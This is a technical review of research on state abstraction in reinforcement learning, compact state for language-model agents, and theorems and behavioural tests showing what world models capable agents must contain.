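Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, train an encoder to group histories by bisimulation. Their method, VIBES, replaces the model-learning part of Dreamer, a widely used program that learns by reconstructing images and then practises inside its model. VIBES maximises the sum over all steps of

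log p̂(z_t | z_{t−1}, a_{t−1}) − log q(z_t | history before t) + log p̂(r_t | z_t, a_t)

The first term scores a model that predicts the new code from the previous code and action. The second term uses a separate network q, called the adversary, which makes the same prediction from the full history. The third term scores the prediction of reward.

In the traffic light example, once the car has crossed the line, the code must record whether it ran a red light, because the coming penalty depends on it. The adversary has the light's color as an input, so it can predict this code. If the previous code left out the light, the first model can't predict it, and the gap between the two predictions lowers the score until the encoder stores the light.

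With a perfect adversary, the score falls short of its maximum by exactly the relevant information the code has lost plus the errors of the two prediction models. The score does not penalise keeping too much, so an encoder that copied the whole history could do just as well. The pressure to discard information comes from the code, which has only 50 numbers, scaled to a fixed overall size and blurred with random noise. Freed and colleagues' theorems do not cover this discarding, so the evidence that VIBES drops distractions is experimental.

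The main experiments use six tasks from the Distracting Control Suite, in which videos play behind a simulated robot, the robot's colour changes and the camera moves. Each program trained for 500,000 steps and was tested on new videos. In the table, HRSSM combines image masking with a bisimulation loss, while CoRe and CURL learn by matching related observations or predictions. The scores for CoRe and CURL come from earlier work.

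| Method | Mean of six tasks | Reacher | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIBES | 701 | 930 | 574 |
| VIBES without the adversary | 606 | 925 | 556 |
| HRSSM | 599 | 598 | 611 |
| CoRe | 586 | 340 | 744 |
| VIBES network trained to reconstruct images | 417 | 360 | 639 |
| CURL | 391 | 253 | 678 |
| DreamerV3 | 277 | 332 | 547 |

The most informative comparison is between VIBES and the same network trained on reconstruction, because they differ mainly in their objective. The mean is 701 for VIBES and 417 for the reconstruction version. However, CoRe and CURL both did significantly better than VIBES on the walking task.

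In Reacher, an arm has to touch a target in a random position. Freed and colleagues suggest that other methods did poorly because they concentrate on what the agent can move, and the arm cannot move the target. That would be the same failure as in the traffic-light example, although they did not test the explanation directly.

Another test placed a robot arm in front of real indoor scenes. VIBES scored 562 at lifting a cube and 757 at turning a tap, against 607 and 851 for DreamerV3. Neither difference was statistically significant with six runs each, but this doesn't establish that the methods are equally good. VIBES used 3.3 million learned parameters, compared with 10.5 million for DreamerV3. Denoised MDP scored 155 and 71 on the two tasks, in results taken from an earlier paper.

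To see what the codes contained, Freed and colleagues looked up the five most similar codes for each image. In the cube task, 41 per cent of DreamerV3's matches shared the image's background, compared with 8 per cent for VIBES. An encoder that ignored the background completely would score about 1 per cent.

In Reacher, VIBES also gave similar codes to scenes that differed only by a rotation of the arm and target together. Merging these scenes makes sense when the task is to reach the target, but rotation would matter in a new task that required the arm to point north. Freed and colleagues acknowledge that information discarded for one reward may be essential for another, so the agent must relearn its code when the reward changes. They contrast VIBES with DreamerV4, which learns a general-purpose code from unlabelled video but needs a much larger model and more data.

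### Small state spaces and larger tasks

Dropping distinctions can also help an agent generalise. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Mustakim and Lehnert, 2026) studies agents that train on small versions of a task and later face larger ones. In the main example, an agent searches an endless grid for a goal and is told only whether each step took it closer ("warm") or farther away ("cold"). The agent starts within three steps of the goal in training and 50 steps away in one test.

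The agent chooses its action based on its last few moves and the responses to them. A memory of one or two steps was too short to show which way the goal lay, and four steps worked best. Each additional step multiplies the number of possible memories by eight, so with longer memories the agent more often met sequences that had never occurred in training and had to act at random.

Their theorem splits the loss on the test task into two parts. The first comes from merging situations that need different treatment, and it shrinks as the number of classes K grows. The second comes from differences between training and testing, including classes that are unfamiliar from training. Under an assumption about how visits are spread over the classes, the loss due to unfamiliar classes is proportional to (K − 1) / (T + K − 1), where T is the number of training steps. With 1,000 steps, this fraction is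 about 1 per cent for 11 classes and 50 per cent for 1,001.

Mustakim and Lehnert conclude that a small set of abstract states is necessary for this kind of generalisation. Their theorem doesn't prove this, because it gives an upper limit on the loss of a large model, and the actual loss could still be small. They also supply the abstractions by hand and leave learning them to future work. The theorem weights errors by how often the agent visits each state, so a rare but decisive alarm could again have little influence.

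A small model also can't make up for missing experience. In another example, a sign tells the agent whether to go left or right along a corridor. An agent that remembers only the sign can handle a corridor of any length, but only if it saw both signs in training.

### Compact state for language-model agents

A language-model agent usually receives its entire history as text before each action, so its input grows at every step. Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, replace the history with a state that a short Python program φ updates:

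s_t = φ(s_{t−1}, o_t, a_{t−1})

The agent itself, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna with fixed instructions, does not change. Let J(φ) be its success rate with the program, J(full) its success rate with the full history, and T(φ) the average number of input tokens (pieces of text) per step. The search maximises

J(φ) − λ T(φ)

subject to J(φ) ≥ 0.9 J(full), and the program must use fewer tokens than the simple one that starts the search. With λ = 0.0005, saving 20 tokens is worth one percentage point of success.

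Chittepu and colleagues compare three standards for deciding whether a state is sufficient:

- Behaviour matching limits the total difference between the action probabilities with the state and with the history, added up over all steps.
- Performance matching limits the difference between the two success rates in either direction.
- The one-sided standard, which they use, limits only a fall in success.

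They prove that, for the same tolerance, a state that meets one standard also meets those below it. The success rate lies between 0 and 1, so changing the action probabilities by some amount at one step can change success by at most that amount. The converse fails, because an agent that looks for a mug in the left cupboard first and one that starts with the right may succeed equally often while behaving differently. In one evaluation, the agent succeeded on 74 per cent of heating tasks with the history and 85 per cent with the program. Performance matching with a tolerance of 7.4 points would reject that program because the two rates differ by 11 points, even though the program's rate is higher.

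The search is a genetic algorithm. A language model edits one program or combines two, and the agent tries the result. To identify missing information, another call to the model compares these attempts with attempts that used the full history. A program that fails the constraints gets up to three repairs. The first program the model wrote met the constraints in only two of the ten task families.

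The tests used household tasks from ALFWorld and science tasks from ScienceWorld, both text-based. The success rates below are averages over three evaluations on tasks that the search had not used.

| Task family | Tokens per step, history → program | Success (%), history → program | What the program keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 281 → 82 | 99.3 → 95.7 | target, held object, places searched |
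| Look in light | 296 → 247 | 98.2 → 100 | object locations, open containers, recent observations |
| Clean and place | 519 → 245 | 69.6 → 73.2 | cleanliness, locations, places searched |
| Heat and place | 555 → 172 | 77.8 → 85.2 | target, required temperature, stage of the task |
| Cool and place | 561 → 167 | 74.5 → 72.5 | target, containers, places searched |
| Two objects | 430 → 402 | 92.0 → 88.5 | recent history |
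| Lifespan | 260 → 136 | 86.1 → 91.7 | living things and their stages of development |
| Forces | 394 → 412 | 63.9 → 69.4 | recent history |
| Classification | 395 → 169 | 43.8 → 45.8 | names, locations, contents of flower pots |
| Genetics | 401 → 247 | 69.4 → 86.1 | plant stages, devices, failed actions |

The programs cut input by up to 71 per cent in ALFWorld and 57 per cent in ScienceWorld. Over all 254 test tasks, success was 1.7 percentage points higher with the programs (95 per cent interval −1.8 to +5.3), so a large average loss is unlikely. Individual task families could still lose more, since some had only 12 test tasks. The Forces results show how noisy such small samples are. The program there keeps everything that happens in an episode, so it gives the agent the same content as the full history, yet the full-history agent scored 42, 92 and 58 per cent in its three evaluations.

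Performance depends on which information the agent keeps as well as how much. When Chittepu and colleagues gave the agent only its most recent history, cut to about the same number of tokens, it did 10 points worse than with the programs. They also hid parts of the state. Hiding the agent's progress through the task lowered success by 36 points, and hiding where it had already searched lowered it by 29. On cleaning tasks, hiding the record of which objects were clean cut success from 73 to 4 per cent, because the agent kept cleaning the same object. Hiding the goal made no measurable difference, because the goal was already in the instructions.

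Token savings are larger on longer tasks. In BabyAI, where an agent looks for objects in a grid of rooms, the program tracked the agent's position and where the agent had last seen the target. This cut the average input from 3,967 tokens to 218. But the search for programs also uses tokens. For pick-and-place tasks, the models that wrote and reviewed programs used about 2 million, so the agent needs roughly 10,000 steps to save that many, not counting the 768 trial episodes.

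### What a fixed agent can and cannot show

Keeping the agent fixed makes the comparison fair, because any change in success must come from the state or from chance. But the state then only has to contain what this agent can use. If a robot always takes the lift, this kind of search would discard the lamp, even though a better robot could use it. In the classification tasks, the agent fails more than half the time even with its full history, so a program that preserves that success rate may have dropped information a more capable agent would need.

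The tests also do not show that the programs are minimal. Two objects and Forces may require a long memory, or the search may have missed a shorter one. Because each program serves one family of tasks, some of its savings come from knowing in advance what the agent will have to do.

Chittepu and colleagues tested whether the ALFWorld programs depend on the agent by giving them, unchanged, to another language model, Qwen-3.5-397B. Its success rate was 1.5 points lower than with the full history (interval −5.9 to +2.5). The result varied by task, and on the look-in-light tasks success fell from 95 to 84 per cent. They recommend repeating the search whenever the agent changes.

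## Checking whether the needed distinctions survived

A robot that takes the lift on every trip earns 6 on average whether or not it remembers the lamp's colour, so its score does not show which distinctions its model has kept. A tester who can't read the model directly has to find situations where losing a distinction would change what the agent does. Such tests are based on theorems about what an agent must represent to perform well.

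### The good regulator theorem

The best-known theorem of this kind is from Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970). It concerns a system in state S and a regulator that gives a response R. Together, S and R determine an outcome Z. The regulator succeeds if it minimises the entropy of Z (its uncertainty in bits). Conant and Ashby prove that the simplest successful regulator gives one fixed response to each state, so R is a function of S. They call such a regulator a model of the system.

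For the proof, suppose an optimal regulator sometimes gives one response and sometimes another in the same state, and the two lead to different outcomes. It could shift probability towards whichever outcome is already more common. That would make the outcomes less evenly spread and lower their entropy, which contradicts the assumption that the regulator was optimal. All the responses it uses in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, so it can drop all but one of them.

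This proves less than the title suggests, because the function may be constant, as *General agents contain world models* points out. A robot that always climbs the stairs earns 4 on every trip. Its payoff has zero entropy, so by this standard no policy is better. The robot counts as a model of the lift although it ignores the lift, and it earns 3.76 less per trip than the robot that reads the lamp. A comment on the Alignment Forum post *fixing the good regulator theorem* makes the same point about a regulator that lets the streets fill with rubbish because that outcome is the easiest to guarantee.

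John Wentworth, who wrote the post, also objects that the proof lets the regulator see the state directly, which leaves it nothing to infer. The repair in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* replaces low entropy with high expected utility and gives the regulator information in two rounds. It sees X, stores a summary M, then sees Y and acts using only M and Y. The second round determines which decision problem the regulator faces. Wentworth adds two conditions:

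- M contains as little information as possible without reducing performance.
- Whenever two values of X lead to different beliefs about the system, the best strategy differs for at least one value of Y.

M must then be equivalent to the belief state given X. If two values of X lead to the same beliefs, the same strategy is best for both, so storing the difference would waste memory. If they lead to different beliefs, the best strategies differ for some value of Y, and a regulator that merged them would choose a worse strategy for at least one of them.

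Suppose the robot sees two lamps with independent errors and must later rely on its memory of them. The lift works with probability 0.99 if both lamps are green, 0.69 if they disagree and 0.06 if both are red. If the stairs always earn 4, the robot needs to remember only whether both lamps were green. If it learns later that the stairs earn 0 today, it should take the lift if the lamps disagreed and the stairs if both were red. A robot that might face either payoff therefore has to remember which of the three cases it saw.

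The repaired theorem covers only optimal regulators that have no more memory than they need. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends one of Wentworth's simpler versions to outcomes that are partly random, but a theorem about real agents also has to allow for mistakes.

### Adapting to a changed environment

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) allows the agent some regret but requires it to cope with many changes to its environment. The agent makes a single decision in an environment described by a causal graph. A tester changes the environment and tells the agent what has changed, and the agent responds with a policy. The tester can set a variable to a fixed value, transform it by a fixed rule, or choose among several such changes at random. The theorem assumes that the decision does not alter the environment variables that determine the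 payoff, that the best policy depends on the environment's probabilities, and that the tester knows the payoffs.

The proof uses the points at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose the lamp is covered, and a tester tells the robot that someone will disable the lift with probability q and otherwise leave it alone. If the lift normally works with probability p, it will work with probability (1 − q)p, and the robot should switch to the stairs once this falls below 0.7. A robot that switches at q = 0.125 acts as if p were 0.7 / 0.875 = 0.8. The tester can find other probabilities in the same way, working back through the causes of the payoff.

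Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all environments, the optimal policies for all such changes determine the causal graph and the probabilities of every variable that influences the payoff. If the agent's regret is small but not zero, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to it, and the recovered graph may omit weak causal links. The exceptions include environments where a variable affects only the spread of an outcome and not its average, since changing that variable never changes the best decision.

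This theorem requires the agent to distinguish causes from indicators. If a robot learns that someone has painted the lamp, it should ignore the lamp. It should ride the lift even when the lamp is red if it learns that someone has repaired the lift.

Few real agents could meet the theorem's conditions. The agent must do well under every change in a very large set, and someone must tell it which change has occurred. The theorem also excludes ordinary Markov decision processes, where actions affect later states.

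### Choices between goals

*General agents contain world models* covers those processes. It keeps the environment's laws fixed and varies the agent's goals instead. The environment has finitely many states, the agent can see the current one, and every state is reachable from every other. A goal may be a sequence of sub-goals, and its depth is the number of sub-goals. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. The agent must not choose its actions at random.

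The tester gives the robot goals that it can meet in two incompatible ways. For example, the robot can press a left button and then have the lift work on at most k of the next ten rides, or press a right button and have it work on more than k. If the lift works with probability 0.8 on each ride, the chance of at most seven successes is 0.32 and of at most eight is 0.62. A capable robot therefore presses right for every k up to 7 and left from 8 on. From this switch, the tester can infer that the robot acts as if the lift works about eight times in ten.

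The error in a transition probability P recovered in this way is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With P = 0.8 and δ = 0.1, the bound is 0.06 for goals of depth 101 and 0.019 for depth 1,001. Even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model if it meets the condition for deep enough goals. The bound guarantees less about rare events. With P = 0.01 and depth 101, it is 0.015, which is larger than P, so the agent might not know that the event is possible.

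The experiments used a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely on some goals, which makes the bound useless, but the recovered models were still accurate on average. The models' errors shrank with depth at roughly the rate in the formula. This suggests that good average performance may be enough to recover an accurate model.

Pursuing new goals requires less causal knowledge than adapting to new environments. If two features of the same moment always change together, an agent can plan from the transition probabilities without knowing which one causes the other. It needs to know the causal direction only if someone might interfere with one of them.

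*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random. The error bound is looser, at 0.10 instead of 0.06 for P = 0.8, δ = 0.1 and depth 101. The proof also needs δ to be below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin to choose between the two halves of each goal would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, yet nothing could be learned from its choices.

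Cifuentes also reduces the number of goals the tester needs. In the simplest version, each goal offers two sequences, such as "the lift works on the next r rides" and "the lift fails on the next ride". With a reliability of 0.8, the first is more likely for r = 7 (0.210 against 0.2) and less likely for r = 8 (0.168 against 0.2). An optimal robot that chooses the first sequence at r = 7 and the second at r = 8 must therefore be acting on a reliability between 0.797 and 0.812.

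The theorem still holds if the agent cannot see the full state, or even if every state looks the same to it. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the goals refer to hidden states and the agent can meet a goal without ever knowing that it has. The goals also have no deadline, so after its first choice the agent can wander at random until it has made enough attempts. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred to observations instead, an agent that could see nothing useful would not need to know the underlying world.

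### The betting argument

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, defines the tests in terms of observations and requires only low average regret. A test is a sequence of actions and a possible result, such as "ride the lift, and it works". After a history h, the result has probability p. The agent bets for or against it, the environment carries out the actions, and the agent succeeds if its bet was right. The bet does not affect what happens.

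The margin m is the distance between p and one half. The better bet wins with probability 1/2 + m and the worse one with probability 1/2 − m. If the agent chooses the worse bet with probability w, its chance of winning is

(1 − w)(1/2 + m) + w(1/2 − m) = 1/2 + m − 2mw

Nayebi measures regret δ as the share of the best possible chance that the agent loses. Dividing the shortfall, 2mw, by 1/2 + m gives

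δ = w × 4m / (1 + 2m)

The fraction increases with m, so mistakes on clear-cut tests are the most expensive. For every test with a margin of at least γ,

w ≤ δ / c(γ), where c(γ) = 4γ / (1 + 2γ)

With γ = 0.25, c is 2/3. An agent that always makes the worse bet at this margin wins 25 per cent of the time instead of 75, and so loses two thirds of its possible success.

Averaging over histories and tests gives the first theorem. If the average regret is 0.02 and the tester draws a history and a test at random, the probability that the test is clear-cut and the agent bets the wrong way is at most 0.02 / (2/3) = 0.03. The agent therefore gets at least 97 per cent of the tests right if all of them are clear-cut, but if only a tenth are, it could get 30 per cent of those wrong.

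### Why the agent cannot merge the histories

The same calculation limits aliasing. Suppose two histories end with the same observation, but a test's result has a probability of at least 0.75 after the first and at most 0.25 after the second. The right bets are then opposite, but an agent with the same memory after both histories must bet for the result with the same probability q. It is wrong with probability 1 − q after the first and q after the second, so its average chance of a wrong bet is one half, whatever q is. Its average regret over the pair is therefore at least c/2, or one third.

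Suppose the tester draws pairs of histories and tests at random. Harmful aliasing occurs when the agent has merged the two histories but the correct bets on the test are clear-cut and opposite. Each such case adds at least c/2 regret, so if harmful aliasing has probability A, the average regret over the pairs is at least A × c/2. With c = 2/3, an average regret of 0.02 means that A is at most 2 × 0.02 / (2/3) = 0.06.

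For the lift robot, suppose the lamp is in the lobby and the robot can't see it from the lift door. The green-lamp and red-lamp histories then end with the same view, but the lift works with probability 0.947 after green and 0.333 after red. Because 0.333 is only 1/6 below one half, this pair does not count at a margin of 0.25. At a margin of 1/6, c is 0.5 and the limit on harmful aliasing rises to 0.08. A robot that has forgotten the colour and always bets on the lift has no regret after green and a regret of 0.5 after red. Its average regret, 0.25, is exactly c/2, so the bound can't be improved in general.

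The theorem also covers changes of regime. Suppose the lift failed on most rides until a mechanic replaced its motor in March, and has worked on most rides since. It looks the same from the door, but the right bet has reversed. An agent with low regret on pairs from before and after March must usually remember which regime it is in. Nayebi compares such lasting internal variables to emotions, because both can influence many decisions at once, but makes no claim about subjective experience.

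If the tests come in several groups, low overall regret limits aliasing in each group, but the limit is looser for smaller groups. For a group that makes up a tenth of the tests, the limit of 0.06 becomes 0.6. For an alarm that appears in one test in a thousand, it becomes 60, which rules nothing out because a probability cannot exceed 1. A tester who cares about the alarm has to test it separately or give it more weight.

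### Fair bets and graded bets

A fair bet shows only whether the agent considers a result more likely than not. Nayebi's counterexample is a machine that will show 0 forever with probability r and 1 forever otherwise. The best bet on every test is the same for any r above one half, so even a perfect set of answers does not distinguish an r of 0.6 from an r of 0.8. The lift robot needs this distinction because it should take the stairs at 0.6 and the lift at 0.8.

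Graded bets solve this by letting the robot choose between betting that the lift will work and taking a lottery ticket that wins with a known probability λ. It should bet on the lift whenever p, the probability it gives to the lift working, is above λ. Suppose there are ten lotteries, with λ at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. A robot that gives the lift a 0.8 probability of working prefers the lift eight times, and one that gives it 0.6 prefers it six times. The share of lotteries the robot turns down is the estimate of p.

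Nayebi proves that with K lotteries the average squared error of this estimate is at most

2 × average regret + 1 / (4K²)

The guarantee is weak unless regret is very low. With ten lotteries and a regret of 0.02, the typical error could be as large as 0.21, enough to confuse 0.6 with 0.8. With 20 lotteries, average regret must be about 0.001 to guarantee a typical error of 0.05. A tester who knows the agent's task can often use fewer lotteries. The lift robot changes its choice at 0.7, so a single lottery at 0.7 tests the distinction the robot needs.

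### A procedure for testing an agent

Together, these results suggest a way to check a model from outside:

1. List pairs of histories that the agent should tell apart. Choose pairs that end with the same observation, so that the agent can't answer from what it currently sees.
2. For each pair, find a continuation that separates them: a series of actions and a result whose probability differs as much as possible between the two histories. Estimate both probabilities from a simulator or repeated trials.
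3. Put the agent through each history and offer it the bet. If the two probabilities are on the same side of one half, use a lottery that lies between them. If the agent can't take bets, give it a task in which the best action differs.
4. Compare its responses after the two histories. If it acts partly at random, repeat the trial until chance is an unlikely explanation for any difference.
5. Include some pairs that the agent should treat alike, to find distinctions it makes without reason.

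The pairs have to include features that matter only in combination. If the electrician wired the lamps backwards in blue corridors, one pair should have a red lamp in both histories and differ only in the colour of the wall.

If the agent's responses reliably differ between the two histories, it has kept some trace of the difference. Identical responses could mean that the agent lost the distinction, or that it kept the distinction but failed to see that it mattered for that bet. Loss becomes the more likely explanation if the responses stay identical across many different continuations. In either case, the agent is not using the distinction where it should.

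### Sequence tests for generative models

The second step can require long continuations. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect Four in which two players drop discs into seven columns until all are full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions without tracking the board. Two positions may differ only in which moves are legal hundreds of turns later.

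Vafa and colleagues therefore test whole sequences, using the logic of the Myhill-Nerode theorem. In their tests, a model accepts a continuation if it gives every step a probability above a threshold, usually 0.01. The compression test checks whether the model accepts the same continuations after two histories that lead to the same state. The distinction test uses two histories that lead to different states, and checks whether the model identifies the continuations that are valid after one but not the other.

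The main example is a set of neural networks that learned to predict the next turn in taxi routes through Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections. Some trained on shortest routes, some on shortest routes with random changes to the street lengths, and some on random walks.

| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Location readable from the network | Compression | Distinction: precision | Distinction: recall |
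|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with altered lengths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Recall is the share of truly separating continuations that the network finds, and precision is the share of the continuations it treats as separating that really are. The sequence tests show that none of the three networks has recovered the map, although the first two columns suggest that all of them have. The two trained on shortest routes do badly on both kinds of sequence test. The network trained on random walks keeps nearly all the distinctions it needs, but half the time it treats two routes to the same place as if they led to different places.

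Vafa and colleagues tested the practical effect by adding detours, sometimes replacing the network's chosen turn with the legal turn it ranked lowest. When each step had a 10 per cent chance of a detour, the network trained on shortest routes completed 6 per cent of its trips, while the network trained on random walks completed all of them. The random-walk network still completed 93 per cent when the chance was 50 per cent. This fits the idea that aliasing does more harm than unnecessary distinctions, but the random-walk network was also trained on far more routes (91 million against 2.9 million) and more unusual turns.

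The same tests on eight language models, all now long out of date, used a puzzle about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 on compression, where the eight models ranged from 0.08 to 0.53.

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, avoid the probability threshold by searching for a single clear error. They trained 24 small networks on chess games and had an opponent play legal moves chosen to provoke an illegal reply. Every network made illegal moves. For one that had trained on ten million random games, the choice of opponent made a large difference:

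| How the opponent chooses its moves | Games in which the network makes an illegal move |
|---|---|
| The legal move the network considers most likely | 17% |
| A random legal move | 67% |
| The legal move that makes an illegal reply most likely | 97% |

A tester who used only ordinary-looking games would have missed most of the errors. Balogh and Jelasity also trained probes, simple programs that estimate the board position from a network's internal activity. In most of the networks, the estimated position had no causal role in choosing the next move. A probe can therefore find a distinction that the network does not use, which is a reason to check behaviour as well.

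Other tests work without a known list of legal moves. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) gives a model small new datasets in which the answers depend only on a proposed set of states, and examines how the model's predictions adapt. For open-ended tasks, where no single answer is correct, *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) checks whether a model's responses are consistent with one another.

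### What the theorems do not force

To achieve low regret, an agent needs to keep only the distinctions that the tests reward. If no test depends on the wall colour, an agent can forget it and still score perfectly. The designer's list of questions therefore limits what any test can establish, just as it limits what a merging criterion can preserve.

*General agents contain world models* proves that we can't bound any transition probability from the choices of an agent that is optimal for immediate (one-step) goals. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. A bet on a single step can reveal more, because the agent has to compare the probability of a result with that of its opposite, rather than compare one action with another.

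Even perfect tests can leave some distinctions undetected. Nayebi describes two systems, A and B, that each contain a hidden coin showing 0 or 1. In system A, the result is whatever the coin shows, whichever of two buttons the agent presses. In system B, button 2 reverses the result. Either button gives each result half the time in both systems, so the two systems give the same predictions about any future press. But if the agent has pressed button 1 and seen a 1, button 2 would have given a 1 in system A and a 0 in system B. An agent that has to explain past failures may need this distinction, and it must get the evidence from somewhere other than its own trials.

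The theorems also do not show where the agent stores its knowledge or whether it uses that knowledge to plan. A tester can recover the lift's reliability from a robot's choices even if the robot stores only an answer for each goal and has no number for the reliability. Nayebi's result on aliasing reveals more about the inside of the agent, since it requires the agent's memory to differ after the two histories. But if the agent can reread its entire history, as many language-model agents can, the history counts as its memory and the condition holds automatically.

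*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) shows that whenever an agent can perform a regulation task, an observer can interpret it as having a model. The paper presents this as a reply to cases from artificial life in which systems perform tasks with no apparent model. Because this interpretation is available for any agent that can perform the task, it can't show that the agent contains a separate modelling component. In the AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), Wentworth describes a similar gap in biology. Biologists say that the bacterium *E. coli* gathers information and keeps an internal model of its surroundings, but they describe it mathematically as a simple dynamical system.

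### Do different agents keep the same distinctions?

Nayebi proves that two agents must divide histories in the same way if three conditions hold. For each test, a history is labeled "for" if the result has a probability of at least 1/2 + γ, "against" if the probability is at most 1/2 − γ, and "unclear" otherwise. The first condition is that both agents' regret approaches zero on the same tests. The second is that neither agent separates histories that have the same labels on every test. The third is that whenever two histories have different labels, one is "for" and the other "against" on some test. The agents' memories are then identical except for the names of their states, so a translator could convert each into the other.

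The last condition is hard to meet. With γ = 0.25, the lift test is labelled "for" after a green lamp and "unclear" after a red one. The labels differ, but the test doesn't require opposite clear-cut bets, so the theorem applies only if some other test does. The ban on extra distinctions is just as hard to meet. The taxi network trained on random walks detected nearly every real difference between places, but it also produced many false ones, and a second network could easily produce different false ones.

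Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis predicts agreement for another reason. According to the hypothesis, only a few details of a physical system affect things far away from it, and these details form a compact summary. Many kinds of agent should therefore learn roughly the same concepts. For example, someone across the room from a container of gas can't use the positions of its molecules, but can use its temperature and pressure.

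Sceptics of the hypothesis reply that the useful summary depends on an agent's goals, senses and memory. The example of the two robots in the corridor supports them, since one needs to know about the lamp and the other about the wall colour, though both are equally visible from a distance. The environment may limit which summaries are available without determining which one an agent keeps. Nayebi's theorem does not settle this, because it assumes that both agents face the same tests. It would support Wentworth's prediction only if agents with different goals still faced largely the same tests, as they might if most goals required them to move around, avoid damage and predict other agents.

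Nayebi cites evidence that neural networks trained on more general tasks develop internal representations that are more similar to each other and to activity in animal brains. This similarity doesn't show that two networks draw the same distinctions, because they can be alike overall and still differ on a rare one, such as the alarm. A more direct test would give two agents the same pairs of histories and count the pairs that one agent distinguishes and the other treats as the same.
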